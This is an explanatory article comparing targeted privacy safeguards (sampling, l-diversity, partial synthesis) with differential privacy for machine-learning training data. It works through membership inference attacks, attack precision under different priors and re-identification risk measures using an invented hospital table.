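# Protecting training data selectively: sampling, l-diversity and partial synthesis compared with differential privacy

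## How a trained model can reveal the data behind it

Organisations train machine learning models on records about people, such as hospital stays, purchases and loan applications. A model's outputs can reveal something about these people, even though training condenses the records into numerical parameters and most finished models contain no copy of any record. There are two broad forms of protection. Targeted safeguards change only the records, values or features that seem to make disclosure possible, while differential privacy limits the influence of every record, risky or not, usually by adding random noise. Protection can make a model less accurate, so the choice depends on what an outsider could learn from the model, and how confidently.

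### Types of disclosure and types of attribute

Most of the vocabulary for describing privacy leaks in machine learning comes from earlier work by statisticians, who were looking for ways to publish useful data without exposing the people in it. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) distinguishes three types of disclosure. Identity disclosure, or re-identification, occurs when an outsider can tell which person a released record belongs to. Attribute disclosure occurs when an outsider can determine or closely estimate a particular person's confidential value, such as a diagnosis or an income. Membership disclosure occurs when an outsider can tell whether a person's data went into the release.

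They regard attribute disclosure as the most serious, because linking a name to a record does little harm unless it also reveals something confidential. Machine learning research has nevertheless concentrated on membership. Outsiders can often query a model but not inspect it, and membership is then frequently the only thing they can plausibly test.

The columns of a data set also fall into types. An identifier, such as a passport number, identifies one person by itself, and anyone releasing data should delete it. A quasi-identifier, such as age, sex or postcode, does not identify anyone by itself but may do so in combination with others. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez cite an estimate that five-digit ZIP code, birth date and sex uniquely identify 87% of the US population. A confidential attribute holds the value the outsider wants to learn.

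This example uses an invented table of eight hospital patients, from which the hospital has deleted the names. Sex, age and district are quasi-identifiers; diagnosis and treatment cost are confidential.

| Record | Sex | Age | District | Diagnosis | Treatment cost (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 40–49 | North | Diabetes | 2,400 |
| 2 | Man | 40–49 | North | Diabetes | 3,100 |
| 3 | Man | 40–49 | North | Diabetes | 5,900 |
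| 4 | Woman | 30–39 | South | Diabetes | 2,700 |
| 5 | Woman | 30–39 | South | Asthma | 900 |
| 6 | Woman | 30–39 | South | Asthma | 1,300 |
| 7 | Woman | 30–39 | South | Depression | 4,800 |
| 8 | Woman | 97 | South | Rare disease | 412,000 |

Suppose first that the hospital publishes the table. A colleague of one of the men knows his age, his district and that he stayed in the hospital. The colleague cannot tell which of records 1 to 3 is his, but still learns his diagnosis because all three records have the same one. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, describes this as attribute disclosure without re-identification. The colleague cannot be sure of the man's treatment cost, since the three costs differ.

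The four women have more varied diagnoses, so their colleagues could not tell which one each woman has, but they could still improve their guesses. Each woman has a two in four chance of asthma, well above the rate in the general population, and a friend who knows that she has neither asthma nor depression can conclude that she has diabetes. In its 2023 guidance on removing identifying information from government data, the US standards institute NIST calls it inferential disclosure when a release lets someone estimate a person's characteristic more accurately than they otherwise could. NIST adds that, under careful definitions, identity and attribute disclosure are just inferential disclosure with high confidence.

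The 97-year-old woman is the only patient of that age in the data, so an outsider who knows her age can find record 8 and learn both of her confidential values. Deleting her age would not necessarily help, because anyone who had heard of a patient with a bill of 412,000 could find her by the cost. A confidential attribute can therefore also act as a quasi-identifier, depending on what the outsider already knows.

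Revealing that a person's record was in the training data can be harmless or very sensitive. *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. An attacker who found a person in its training data would learn that the person had visited one of the hospitals during the data collection period. If every patient in the data had HIV, the attacker would also learn that the person had HIV. Domingo-Ferrer points out that this holds even when the data set has no column for the disease.

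### Why a model behaves differently on its training records

Publishing a model is a different act from publishing the table, because an outsider then has to work backwards from the model's outputs. (A few kinds of model are exceptions. Support vector machines and k-nearest neighbours models, as the ICO notes, store some of their training records by design.)

Suppose the hospital keeps the table private and uses it to train a model that takes a patient's sex, age, district and diagnosis and returns a probability for each of several cost bands. Eight records are far too few for a useful model, but enough to illustrate the mechanism. The training algorithm makes many small adjustments to the model's parameters, each intended to reduce the loss. The loss penalizes the model for giving the correct answer too little probability, and for classification it is usually minus the logarithm of that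 probability. Because the algorithm computes its adjustments only from the training records, the loss usually ends up lower on those records than on new ones.

An overfitted model has learned details and noise peculiar to its training records along with the general pattern, so on average it performs much better on those records than on unseen data from the same population. According to the ICO, too many features or too few examples can cause overfitting.

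A model's accuracy can understate how differently it treats training data and new data. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their baseline model correctly classified 99.94% of its training images and 93.63% of the test images, but its average loss was 71 times as high on the test images (0.2272) as on the training images (0.0032). Those losses correspond to a probability for the correct class of about 99.7% on a typical training image and about 80% on a typical new one (taking geometric means). Anyone who can see the model's confidence can use this difference to help infer whether an image was in the training data. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as more varied image augmentation and dropout, which switches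 off random parts of the network during training, reduced the ratio of test loss to training loss to 1.88 and slightly raised test accuracy to 94.09%. Reducing overfitting is therefore a protection that takes unusually little extra work, since developers want to do it anyway.

Overfitting only partly explains why models leak information about their training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) compared models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on the same shopping data. The Google model leaked more than either Amazon model, although its gap between training and test accuracy was about 34 percentage points, compared with about 50 for one of the Amazon models. They concluded that a model's type and structure also matter. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) later defined the connection between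 overfitting and leakage precisely in many settings. It also included a training algorithm that deliberately creates a vulnerability through the model's structure.

Some records are also easier than others to identify as training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers trained many models on random halves of a data set and compared each example's loss when it was in the training data with its loss when it wasn't. The two sets of losses overlapped heavily for some examples and were far apart for others. Outliers can have an outsized effect on the model. In the hospital's table, if record 1 is removed, the model can still learn much the same thing from two similar men, but if record 8 is removed, no similar patient remains.

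However, a model can reveal something about a person without having been trained on that person's record. If the hospital's model shows that diabetes raises treatment costs, an outsider can apply the finding to any diabetic, including people who were never patients there. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid such inferences, because they rest on facts about the whole population. A privacy safeguard can address only the extra information that an outsider gains about a person because that person's record was in the training data.

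### How a membership inference attack works

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to detect that extra information. The attacker has a candidate record, can query the model, and wants to know whether the record was in the training data.

The simplest membership inference attack labels a record as a member of the training data if the model's loss on it falls below a threshold that is the same for all records. However, the loss can also be low because the record is easy to predict. A typical man with diabetes, for example, may get a low loss whether or not his record was in the data. When Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of images on which their model's loss was lowest, which this attack would rate as the most likely members, only 48% had been in the training data.

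Shadow models provide a fairer comparison. The attacker collects data similar to the target's training data and trains models that imitate the target. Since the attacker chose the training records, the attacker knows which were members of each shadow model's data and can study how outputs differ between members and non-members. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the technique, used these labelled outputs to train a further model that sorts records into "in" and "out". Carlini and colleagues tailored the comparison to each record in their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA. In outline:

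1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the candidate record and half without it.
2. For each half, the attacker fits a bell curve to the models' confidence in the record's correct label, after a rescaling that makes the values roughly normal.
3. The attacker queries the target model on the record and calculates how much better its confidence fits the "with" curve than the "without" curve.
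4. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker declares the record a member.

Shadow models trained without the 97-year-old woman's record might give the top cost band a probability of about 5%, and those trained with it about 90%. If the hospital's model returns 88%, that fits the models trained with her record far better. For record 1, the figures might be 70% and 72%, too close for one query to show whether the record was in the training data. A record like the woman's, whose presence is unusually easy to detect, is called a vulnerable record.

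An attacker can also use membership tests to search for an unknown value. Domingo-Ferrer describes testing a person's record repeatedly with a different diagnosis filled in each time, such as diabetes, asthma or depression. Even if every test were perfect, the result would depend on the group. Only diabetes would come back positive for the men in the table. Three diagnoses would come back positive for the women, leaving the attacker as uncertain as someone reading the table.

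### How much a positive result is worth

Two rates describe the errors of a real test. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the attacker can reduce false alarms but will miss more members.

Overall accuracy is a poor summary of the trade-off between true and false positives. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

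For the person whom an attack flags, the more direct question is how likely the flag is to be correct. That is the precision, and it depends on a further quantity, the prior *p*: the share of members among the people whom the attacker might test. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, proposed judging attacks by a precision that takes the prior into account:

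precision = *p* · TPR / (*p* · TPR + (1 − *p*) · FPR)

Precision is the proportion of all candidates whom the attack flags correctly, divided by the proportion it flags at all. If there are 10,000 candidates and the prior is 10%, then 1,000 are members and 9,000 are not. An attack with a TPR of 2.2% flags 22 of the members and misses the other 978. With an FPR of 0.001%, it also raises 0.09 false alarms on average, so its precision is 22 / 22.09, or about 99.6%. With an FPR of 0.1%, it raises 9 false alarms on average, and its precision falls to 22 / 31, or about 71%. These rates come from attacks on CIFAR-10 models in the comparison by Carlini and colleagues, where LiRA had the lower FPR and an older method had the higher one.

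The same calculation with other priors, keeping the TPR at 2.2%, gives:

| Prior *p* | Precision at FPR 0.001% | Precision at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.95% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 99.6% | 71% |
| 1% | 95.7% | 18% |

At a prior of 1%, more than four in five of the weaker attack's flags are wrong. An attacker may also miss the intended FPR. Without the target's training data, the attacker has to set the threshold using shadow models, and Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues found that such thresholds transfer imperfectly.

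Researchers disagree about which prior is realistic. Jayaraman and colleagues argue that it is usually far below 50%. In an epidemic, for example, the members might be the patients admitted to one hospital and the non-members the rest of the city. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, use 10% and consider even that conservative. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives a counterexample in which an attacker knows that someone took part in one of two medical studies, each on a different condition, but not which one. The prior is then about 50%, and a positive result reveals the condition. Low priors seem right for an attacker searching through a population, but much less so for a relative, employer or insurer who already knows a good deal about one person.

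The proposals for reducing these risks differ in which records they affect. Jebreel and colleagues favour targeted safeguards. Sampling leaves some people out of the training data, so a matching record may belong to someone else. l-diversity requires variety in the confidential values of people who share quasi-identifiers, and the three men with diabetes lack this variety. Partial synthesis replaces selected values, such as the cost of 412,000, with draws from a statistical model. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing any one record can change the trained model, so nobody has to identify the risky records beforehand.

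## The argument for protecting only what is at risk

Domingo-Ferrer notes that differential privacy, at settings strong enough to be meaningful, can lower a model's accuracy by a two-digit percentage, and he doubts that the threat usually justifies this loss. A membership inference attack can establish something about a person with certainty only if the training data have particular features. An organisation can therefore look for those features and change only them. Jebreel and colleagues, whose group includes Domingo-Ferrer, turn this argument for targeted safeguards into conditions that practitioners can check.

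### The conditions for a certain inference

Domingo-Ferrer imagines an attacker, Alice, who wants to know whether a model's training data included her neighbour Neil. She knows his quasi-identifiers, such as his age, sex and postcode, and her attack indicates that records with the same values were in the data. She can be certain that one of them is Neil's only if the data are exhaustive, meaning they contain every member of the population they describe. Otherwise the records may all belong to other people who share those values, and Neil can plausibly deny that he was in the data.

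To be certain of a confidential value such as Neil's income, Alice also needs all the matching records to have the same value, or nearly the same. Jebreel and colleagues call this "uniqueness of confidential attribute values", a slightly misleading name because the value only has to be unique among the matching records and can be very common in the population.

They also require that the attacker's prior knowledge be plausible, because an attack that presupposes too much or too specific information about the target is "contrived and unrealistic". These requirements together form condition C0 of their framework, which concerns the data and not the attack. If C0 fails, they argue, no membership attack can succeed, however well someone designs it. (Four further conditions concern the model and the attack, and the group used all five to review 13 published attacks.)

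They therefore advise an organisation to check whether its data meet the conditions before training a model. If the data don't, it should avoid protections that make the model less useful. If they do, it should change the problematic features, for example by sampling or partial synthesis, and make sure the model is not overfitted. Domingo-Ferrer expects this to be fairly easy, because few training sets are exhaustive and confidential values usually vary already.

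Suppose the eight records in the hospital's table cover every patient treated there in one month. A colleague who knows that one of the men was a patient that month can be certain of his diagnosis but not his treatment cost, because the three matching records list the same diagnosis but different costs.

Suppose instead that the hospital treated six men in their forties from the North and used only three of their records. The man may be one of the three it left out, and those three may have had other illnesses, so the colleague can no longer be certain of his diagnosis.

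Leaving out other patients does not protect the 97-year-old woman if her own record stays in. If she is the only woman of that age in the district, a matching record must be hers, even if half of the hospital's other patients are missing. The attacker therefore doesn't need the data to be exhaustive, only to know that nobody outside the data matches. Domingo-Ferrer allows for this when he discusses sampling, where the risk depends on the chance that a record unique in the sample is also unique in the population.

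### The membership paradox

Jebreel and colleagues also argue that membership attacks face a paradox. A positive result can prove that the target was in the training data only if the data are exhaustive, meaning that they include every member of the population. But in that case the attacker knew the answer before running the attack. Their example is a national census, where nobody needs an attack to find out that a resident is included. They conclude that the paradox limits the threat however the attack is designed.

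The colleague in the first version of the hospital example fits this description. He knew that the man had been a patient and that the data covered all patients, so he would have learned nothing from a membership test. He learned the diagnosis because all three matching records had the same one.

The argument holds against an attacker who needs certainty, knows who belongs to the population and has only a few facts about the target. Real attackers may differ on each of these points.

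### Probable inferences

Deniability is a matter of degree. Suppose that *N* people in the population share the attributes that the attacker knows, *n* of them are in the training data, and the attacker has no other information about who is in the data. Each of these *N* people then has an *n*/*N* chance of being in the data. For the six men, the chance is 3/6, or 50%. If a data set contained a random 95% of a population, each person would have only a 5% chance of being absent from it, even though the data set would not be exhaustive.

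Jebreel and colleagues require a membership attack to reach a precision of only 95%, which they consider enough to counter a claim of plausible deniability. It is hard to see why the data should have to meet a standard of 100%. They also write that a threatening attack should significantly shift the attacker's prior belief about the target, and a shift from 5% to 60% would do that while leaving the attacker uncertain.

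They reply that uncertain inferences "may provide leads for further investigation" but still leave people able to deny the claim. How much this helps depends on who draws the inference. A journalist who wants to publish someone's diagnosis needs something close to proof, but an insurer sets prices by probabilities, and an employer choosing between two applicants can act on a 60% chance of illness. The person may never learn of the inference and so have no chance to deny it.

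*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2024) gives a better argument that an attacker's uncertainty protects people. Suppose an attack guesses one person's diagnosis correctly only because that person's record was in the data, but its guesses overall are no more reliable than guesses about people outside the data. The person is still protected, because the attacker cannot tell the correct guess from the wrong ones. This argument applies when the attacker's guesses are no better than that baseline, but the insurer's 60% might be well above it. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall et al., 2026) also reports that European data protection authorities consider a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant for every person concerned, so a model can fail their test even if the attacker is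 never certain.

An attack can also be nearly certain about a few people but useless against most. Francis and Wagner (2025) collect examples from published data in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*. Researchers re-identified only 2 of 50 targets in a Netflix data set with very high confidence, and 3 of 135 in data from online courses. In an attack on US census statistics, the Census Bureau could predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. The conditions in C0 therefore need to be checked for each group of matching records, because a data set that does not meet them as a whole can still contain people like the 97-year-old woman.

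### Exhaustive for which population?

Suppose that a clinic treating only HIV trains a model on the records of all its patients. Anyone who knows that the target is a patient there already knows that the target's record is in the training data. But a neighbour who doesn't know this would learn from a reliable positive result in a membership inference attack that the target has HIV. The paradox that membership in exhaustive data is already known assumes that the attacker chooses targets from the population that the data cover, whereas the neighbour's possible targets include people who aren't patients at the clinic.

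Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can itself be a privacy violation when the data come from a sensitive context, such as an addiction treatment programme. They treat such a data set as one in which all members share a single confidential value. That satisfies their second requirement, but it makes the first, that the data be exhaustive, largely irrelevant. If the programme used only half of its patients' records, the data would no longer be exhaustive, yet everyone in them would still have been treated for addiction.

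Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025), in *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, distinguish the two situations by whether an attacker learns *population-defining* information, such as an HIV diagnosis, or *sample-defining* information, such as which drug the participants in a study of HIV patients took. They simulated both with a population based on Ottawa's, containing 322,835 young people, of whom 2,172 had HIV. They generated synthetic records from the data of a random 1,000 of those with HIV, and the attacker declared a target a member of the training data if the target's record matched a synthetic one. The attacker's precision could be much lower when the targets came from all young people than when they came only from those with HIV.

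The membership priors explain much of the difference. Among young people with HIV, 1,000 in 2,172 are members, or 46%, compared with 0.3% among all young people. If people without HIV trigger false alarms as often as people with it, an attack that flags 2.2% of members and 0.1% of non-members would have a precision of about 95% in the first group and 6% in the second. A positive result is least reliable where it would reveal the most, so the paradox partly holds even in sensitive contexts. However, if the attack's false positive rate were 0.001%, its precision among all young people would be about 87%. A neighbour who had seen the target enter the clinic would also start from a much higher prior.

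Francis and Wagner (2024) make the related criticism that most papers reporting membership tests assume a 50% prior probability of membership, and that many do not discuss what membership would reveal. Their example is the Texas hospital records that Shokri and colleagues used, which were not selected by disease, so membership reveals only that someone went to hospital. They also calculate that, with one member for every 30 non-members, even the attack by Carlini and colleagues reaches 95% precision for only 1 in 8,000 targets.

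The error rates they list do not support a figure that low. In one case, the attack correctly flags 20% of the people in the training data, with a false positive rate of 0.01%. With 30 non-members for every member, that gives a precision of 98.5%. Their point about what membership reveals is more convincing, because a hospital visit is usually much less sensitive than a diagnosis.

The exception for sensitive contexts is probably large in medicine. A model that predicts how a disease will progress must be trained on patients who have it, so membership in the training data reveals the diagnosis. One of the data sets in the review by Jebreel and colleagues consists of hepatitis patients, and they judge it safe from certain attribute disclosure because it does not include all such patients. Yet by their own account of sensitive contexts, reliably identifying someone as a member would reveal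 that the person has hepatitis. Outside medicine, the exception would cover models trained only on people in debt or with criminal convictions, but not models trained on a shop's customers or a country's taxpayers. Pilgram and colleagues give the less obvious example of a vaccine trial, where an opponent of vaccination could infer from membership that a participant supports it.

### How much the attacker knows

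Neil can deny that a record is his because Alice knows only facts about him that other people share. Researchers usually assume a much better informed attacker. In Jebreel and colleagues' own formal definition of the attack, the attacker receives the complete record, including the label the model is meant to predict, and must decide whether it was in the training data.

Few people have the same complete record as someone else. Three men in the hospital's table have the same sex, age band, district and diagnosis, but only one had a bill of €5,900. A correct positive result for his full record points to him even if the hospital left out most of its patients. He could still say the test was wrong, but could no longer easily say the record was someone else's.

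The requirement of plausible knowledge is meant to answer this objection. Someone who holds the complete record already knows the diagnosis and can learn only that the record was in the data. This is a good answer when the record contains the secret, but a weaker one when being in the dataset reveals it. The records of an HIV clinic, for example, may list ages, weights and blood counts without any column for HIV. An insurer or another hospital could hold all of those values and still not know that the person attended the clinic.

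Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attack with Partial Features*, tested an attacker with less information. Their example is someone who knows a hospital patient's age, gender and race but not the rest of the record. Trying every possible combination of the missing values would take too long, so their method works in two stages:

1. The attacker fixes the known values and adjusts the unknown ones until the model's loss is as low as possible.
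2. The attacker checks whether the completed record looks like a typical record or an anomaly. A training record tends to pull the reconstruction towards realistic values, while a combination that was not in the data tends to produce odd ones.

With 40% of the features missing, the attack scored about 0.6 on a collection of photographs and on a table of numerical data. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. The attacker also needed full access to the model's parameters and a set of complete records from the same population. This result supports Jebreel and colleagues' argument, since the attack did only slightly better than chance without part of the attacker's knowledge. The attack is an early attempt at the problem, though, and later ones may do better.

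It is also hard to decide in advance which attributes an attacker could know. Pilgram and colleagues recommend that the organisation holding the data choose the quasi-identifiers for each case, but 2 of the 13 experts on their panel disagreed. A single column can contain both public and private facts. For example, photographs may reveal that someone is obese, while a patient with a rare kidney disease may not even recognise its name. A safeguard based on a fixed list of quasi-identifiers will fail against an attacker who knows something not on it.

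### Patterns in the population

Some attacks that seem to extract a person's confidential value from a model may only be predicting it from general patterns. Statisticians fill gaps in surveys in a similar way, by imputation, which predicts a missing value from the record's other values and from patterns in similar records. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attacks on a model with imputation by someone who had no access to the model.

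In one experiment, they tried to find Hispanic patients among 10,000 training records from Texas hospitals. Random guesses would be right about 28% of the time, because that was the share of patients who were Hispanic. The imputer and the attackers had the same number of other records from which to learn general patterns. A *black-box* attacker could also query the model, and a *white-box* attacker could inspect its internal units and find those whose activity correlated most with ethnicity. Both attackers combined what they found with imputation. The table gives the share of each method's 100 most confident guesses that were correct.

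| Method | 5,000 other records | 500 other records | 50 other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack | 64% | 51% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the model made almost no difference. With fewer records, the white-box attack did clearly better than imputation. Most of the black-box attack's gains across the experiments were within the margin of error. The attacker therefore learned something useful from the model, but mostly about patients in general.

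Two further tests support the reading that the inference did not depend on any one person's record. In the first, the researchers removed the records of the Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had exposed and imputation had missed, an average of 38.6 people, and retrained the model. The attack still exposed 23.4 of them, along with 10.8 others who had not been vulnerable before. In the second, they trained the model with strong differential privacy, which did not stop the inference either. The white-box attack on its own was right 49% of the time about people in the training data and 48% of the time about people outside it.

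Later work suggests that queries alone can sometimes add more than these results imply. Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, trained models to predict income from census data and varied the correlation between income and marital status, the value the attacker tries to guess. Black-box attacks improved as the correlation grew stronger. Imputation did not improve as much because the imputer's own data lacked the strong correlation, a mismatch the researchers consider more likely in practice than a perfect match. They also found that an attack with mediocre average performance could do very well against particular groups. Their proposed defence balances the correlation across groups, so it changes a property of the dataset but does not single out individual records.

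People disagree about whether an inference from a general pattern can violate someone's privacy. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) argues that it does not. Medical studies showed that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that a man smokes can infer that he has a raised risk, but the studies did not violate his privacy. The signatories include several founders of differential privacy. Their critics largely agree on this point. For example, Pilgram and colleagues, whose co-authors include Domingo-Ferrer and Francis, recommend measuring attribute disclosure against how well an attacker can predict the same value for people outside the data.

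Jayaraman and Evans accept the distinction for research but point out that it makes no difference to a person harmed by the inference. People can protect themselves by withholding their records if the leak depends on those records, but not if it comes from a general pattern. Publishing the model may also expose the pattern, since many populations have no public statistics from which an attacker could learn it.

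Using people outside the data as the baseline also creates a difficulty for the second requirement in C0. If the hospital removes record 1, its table still shows two other men in their forties from the North, both with diabetes, and the colleague would probably guess that the first man has it too. The guess would rest on only two cases and would no longer be certain, but most of the inference would survive. Under C0 the three men are a clear case of disclosure, but compared with a non-member, each man's own record adds fairly little to what the colleague can infer. The 97-year-old woman's bill of €412,000 is a problem under both approaches, because nobody could infer it without her record.

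## Sampling: leaving people out of the training data

An organisation whose records cover a whole population can make its training data non-exhaustive by training only on a random sample. A model cannot leak a record it never used, so the records of people left out are fully protected, although the model can still reveal general patterns that apply to them. Protection for people in the sample depends on the attacker's doubt about whether a matching record is really theirs. Statisticians who publish census and survey records have worked out how to measure that doubt.

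### How often a unique match is correct

A record is *sample unique* if no other record in the sample has the same quasi-identifiers, and *population unique* if nobody else in the population has them. If the hospital treated six men in their forties from the North and sampled only one, his record would be sample unique but not population unique, because it could belong to any of the six. The 97-year-old woman's record would be both sample unique and population unique.

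An obvious measure of risk is Pr(PU | SU), the share of sample-unique records that are also population unique. Domingo-Ferrer notes that this share falls as the sample becomes a smaller part of the population. Under this measure, a record counts as safe even if only two people in the population match it, although an attacker who guessed between them would be right half the time. *A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Microdata* (Skinner and Elliot, 2002) therefore proposes θ, the probability that a unique match is correct. It equals the number of sample-unique records divided by the number of people in the population who match any of them.

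Suppose that a sample has four unique records, and that one, two, two and five people in the population have the matching quasi-identifiers. The results depend on the measure:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sample uniques that are population unique | 1 / 4 | 25% |
| Chance of a correct match if the attacker picks a record and looks for its owner | (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/5) / 4 | 55% |
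| θ: chance of a correct match if the attacker picks people and looks for their records | 4 / (1 + 2 + 2 + 5) | 40% |

θ is lower than 55% because an attacker who picks people at random will more often pick someone from the group of five, where most matches are wrong. Skinner and Elliot consider this the more plausible attack, since it uses the whole file and not just one record from it.

θ also has a practical advantage. An organisation that holds only a sample cannot count population uniques, and attempts to estimate their number have depended heavily on modelling assumptions. It can estimate θ from three numbers: the sampling fraction π, the number of sample uniques *n*₁, and the number of pairs *n*₂, meaning combinations of quasi-identifiers that exactly two sampled people share.

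estimated θ = π · *n*₁ / (π · *n*₁ + 2(1 − π) · *n*₂)

The formula comes from a simulated attack on the sample. Take one record out at random, put a copy back with probability π, and look for a unique match. There are two ways to find one:

1. The record was unique and the copy went back, so the match is correct. This can happen with *n*₁ records, each with probability π.
2. The record was one of a pair and the copy did not go back, so its twin is now a unique but false match. This can happen with 2*n*₂ records, each with probability 1 − π.

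If a sample has 400 unique records and 300 pairs, and it covers 5% of the population, the estimate is 20 / (20 + 570), or about 3%. Put differently, the 400 records match an estimated 11,800 people, and only 400 of those matches are correct. If a sample with the same counts covers half of its population, the estimate is 200 / (200 + 300), or 40%. (These would have to be two different populations, because enlarging a sample changes both counts.)

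Skinner and Elliot tested the method on 1991 census records for about 450,000 people in one area of Great Britain. The quasi-identifiers were age, sex, marital status, ethnic group, economic status and country of birth. On average, θ was 4.3% for 2% samples, 10.5% for 5% samples and 19.9% for 10% samples. The average error of the estimates was below 0.1 percentage points. Skinner and Elliot suggest that an agency might require θ to stay below a limit such as 10%. The 2% samples would easily meet that limit, while the 5% samples would slightly exceed it.

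The estimator can fail badly if people enter the sample in groups. Suppose a survey selects whole households of one or two people, and the members of each household share their quasi-identifiers with each other but with nobody outside it. Every unique record must then come from a one-person household, so every unique match is correct and θ is 100%. But the two-person households produce many pairs in the sample, which the formula wrongly counts as evidence that the unique records also match people outside the sample, so the estimate can be close to zero.

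### Averages and individuals

θ is a single figure for a whole file. The National Academies, in *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance in the Survey of Income and Program Participation* (2024), describe it as a measure of "fishing", in which an attacker looks for any match at all, and say that statistical agencies generally need to consider more than this. They recommend also estimating how many sample uniques are population unique and how many correct matches to expect if an attacker tries to identify every unique record. In the example with four records, these figures are 1 and 2.2.

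A low rate of population uniqueness gives little assurance about the remaining records. Jiang, Mosquera and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* that an attacker can still have a 50% chance of identifying a record in a data set without any population uniques, if everyone has exactly one double. Data custodians commonly recommend a threshold of 9% for this risk, which the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada also use.

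An organisation can also estimate the risk for each record. Skinner and Holmes (1998), in *Estimating the re-identification risk per record in microdata*, applied such measures to a 10% sample of the British census and could tell which records unique in the sample were also unique in the population. These estimates help an organisation find the people whom sampling does not protect. They could also help an attacker, because the method needs only the sample and some modelling assumptions.

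### The challenge from Rocher and colleagues

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, developed this possibility into a general argument against sampling as a safeguard. Agencies rely heavily on sampling. The US Census Bureau releases only 1% of its census records, and other countries release between 0.07% and 10%. Rocher and colleagues reject the claim that such samples give people plausible deniability.

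Their example is an insurer that publishes records on 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record with an employee's sex, birth date, ZIP code and breast cancer diagnosis, which the employee had disclosed himself, and learns from it that his recent treatment failed. The insurer replies that the record might belong to any of its 99,000 other customers. The researchers calculate how believable this reply is:

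1. From the sample, they estimate how common each value of each attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes is related. They combine these estimates in a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that joins separate distributions into one.
2. The model gives the probability *p* that a random person has the target's exact combination of values.
3. In a population of *n* people, the chance that nobody else has that combination is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.
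4. The chance that a match is correct is somewhat higher, because the attacker may guess correctly even when there are several candidates.

They applied this to William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts whom Latanya Sweeney had identified in hospital data in the 1990s from his ZIP code, birth date and sex. The model gave a 58% chance that he was unique and a 77% chance that the match was correct. Including his number of children, five, would have raised the chance of a correct match to 99.8%.

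The model was fairly reliable even with little data. When the researchers trained it on 1% samples of US populations, only 5.3% of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique. The average across their five data collections was 6.7%.

Their best-known finding is that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans. They calculated this figure for Massachusetts, using a 5% public sample, and only the paper's abstract extends it to the whole country. The difference probably matters little if location is one of the attributes, because people in other states cannot share a Massachusetts ZIP code.

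These results differ from those of the British census study, in which a unique match in a 2% sample was correct only about 4% of the time, because the studies used very different attributes. The British study had age in years and no location within the area, while Sweeney had an exact birth date and a ZIP code. With 15 attributes, hardly anyone has the same values as someone else, so a sample contains almost no matching pairs. If there are none (*n*₂ = 0), Skinner and Elliot's formula gives a 100% chance that a unique match is correct, at any sampling fraction.

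A falling average can mislead. As a sample shrinks, more of its records become unique only because matching records were left out, and these harmless uniques lower θ. The number of people in the population who share a particular person's attributes stays the same, so for someone like the 97-year-old woman, sampling reduces the risk only by making her less likely to be in the sample.

Critics have mostly questioned how much an attacker could know. When the paper appeared, Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology, told the Science Media Centre that its implications for British medical research were "not strong". Researchers who use the UK's medical databases cannot see exact birth dates or postcodes, and the databases are not public. This is a good reply for those databases, but their protection then comes more from coarser attributes and restricted access than from sampling.

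An older objection is that an attacker needs a complete list of the population to be sure that a person is unique. *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision* reports that Daniel Barth-Jones called this the "myth of the perfect population register" in 2012. Rocher and colleagues avoid the problem with a model that estimates uniqueness from the sample. The attacker still has to know the target's attributes as the data set records them. Skinner and Elliot extend their measure to cover differences between the attacker's information and the recorded data, which make correct matches less likely.

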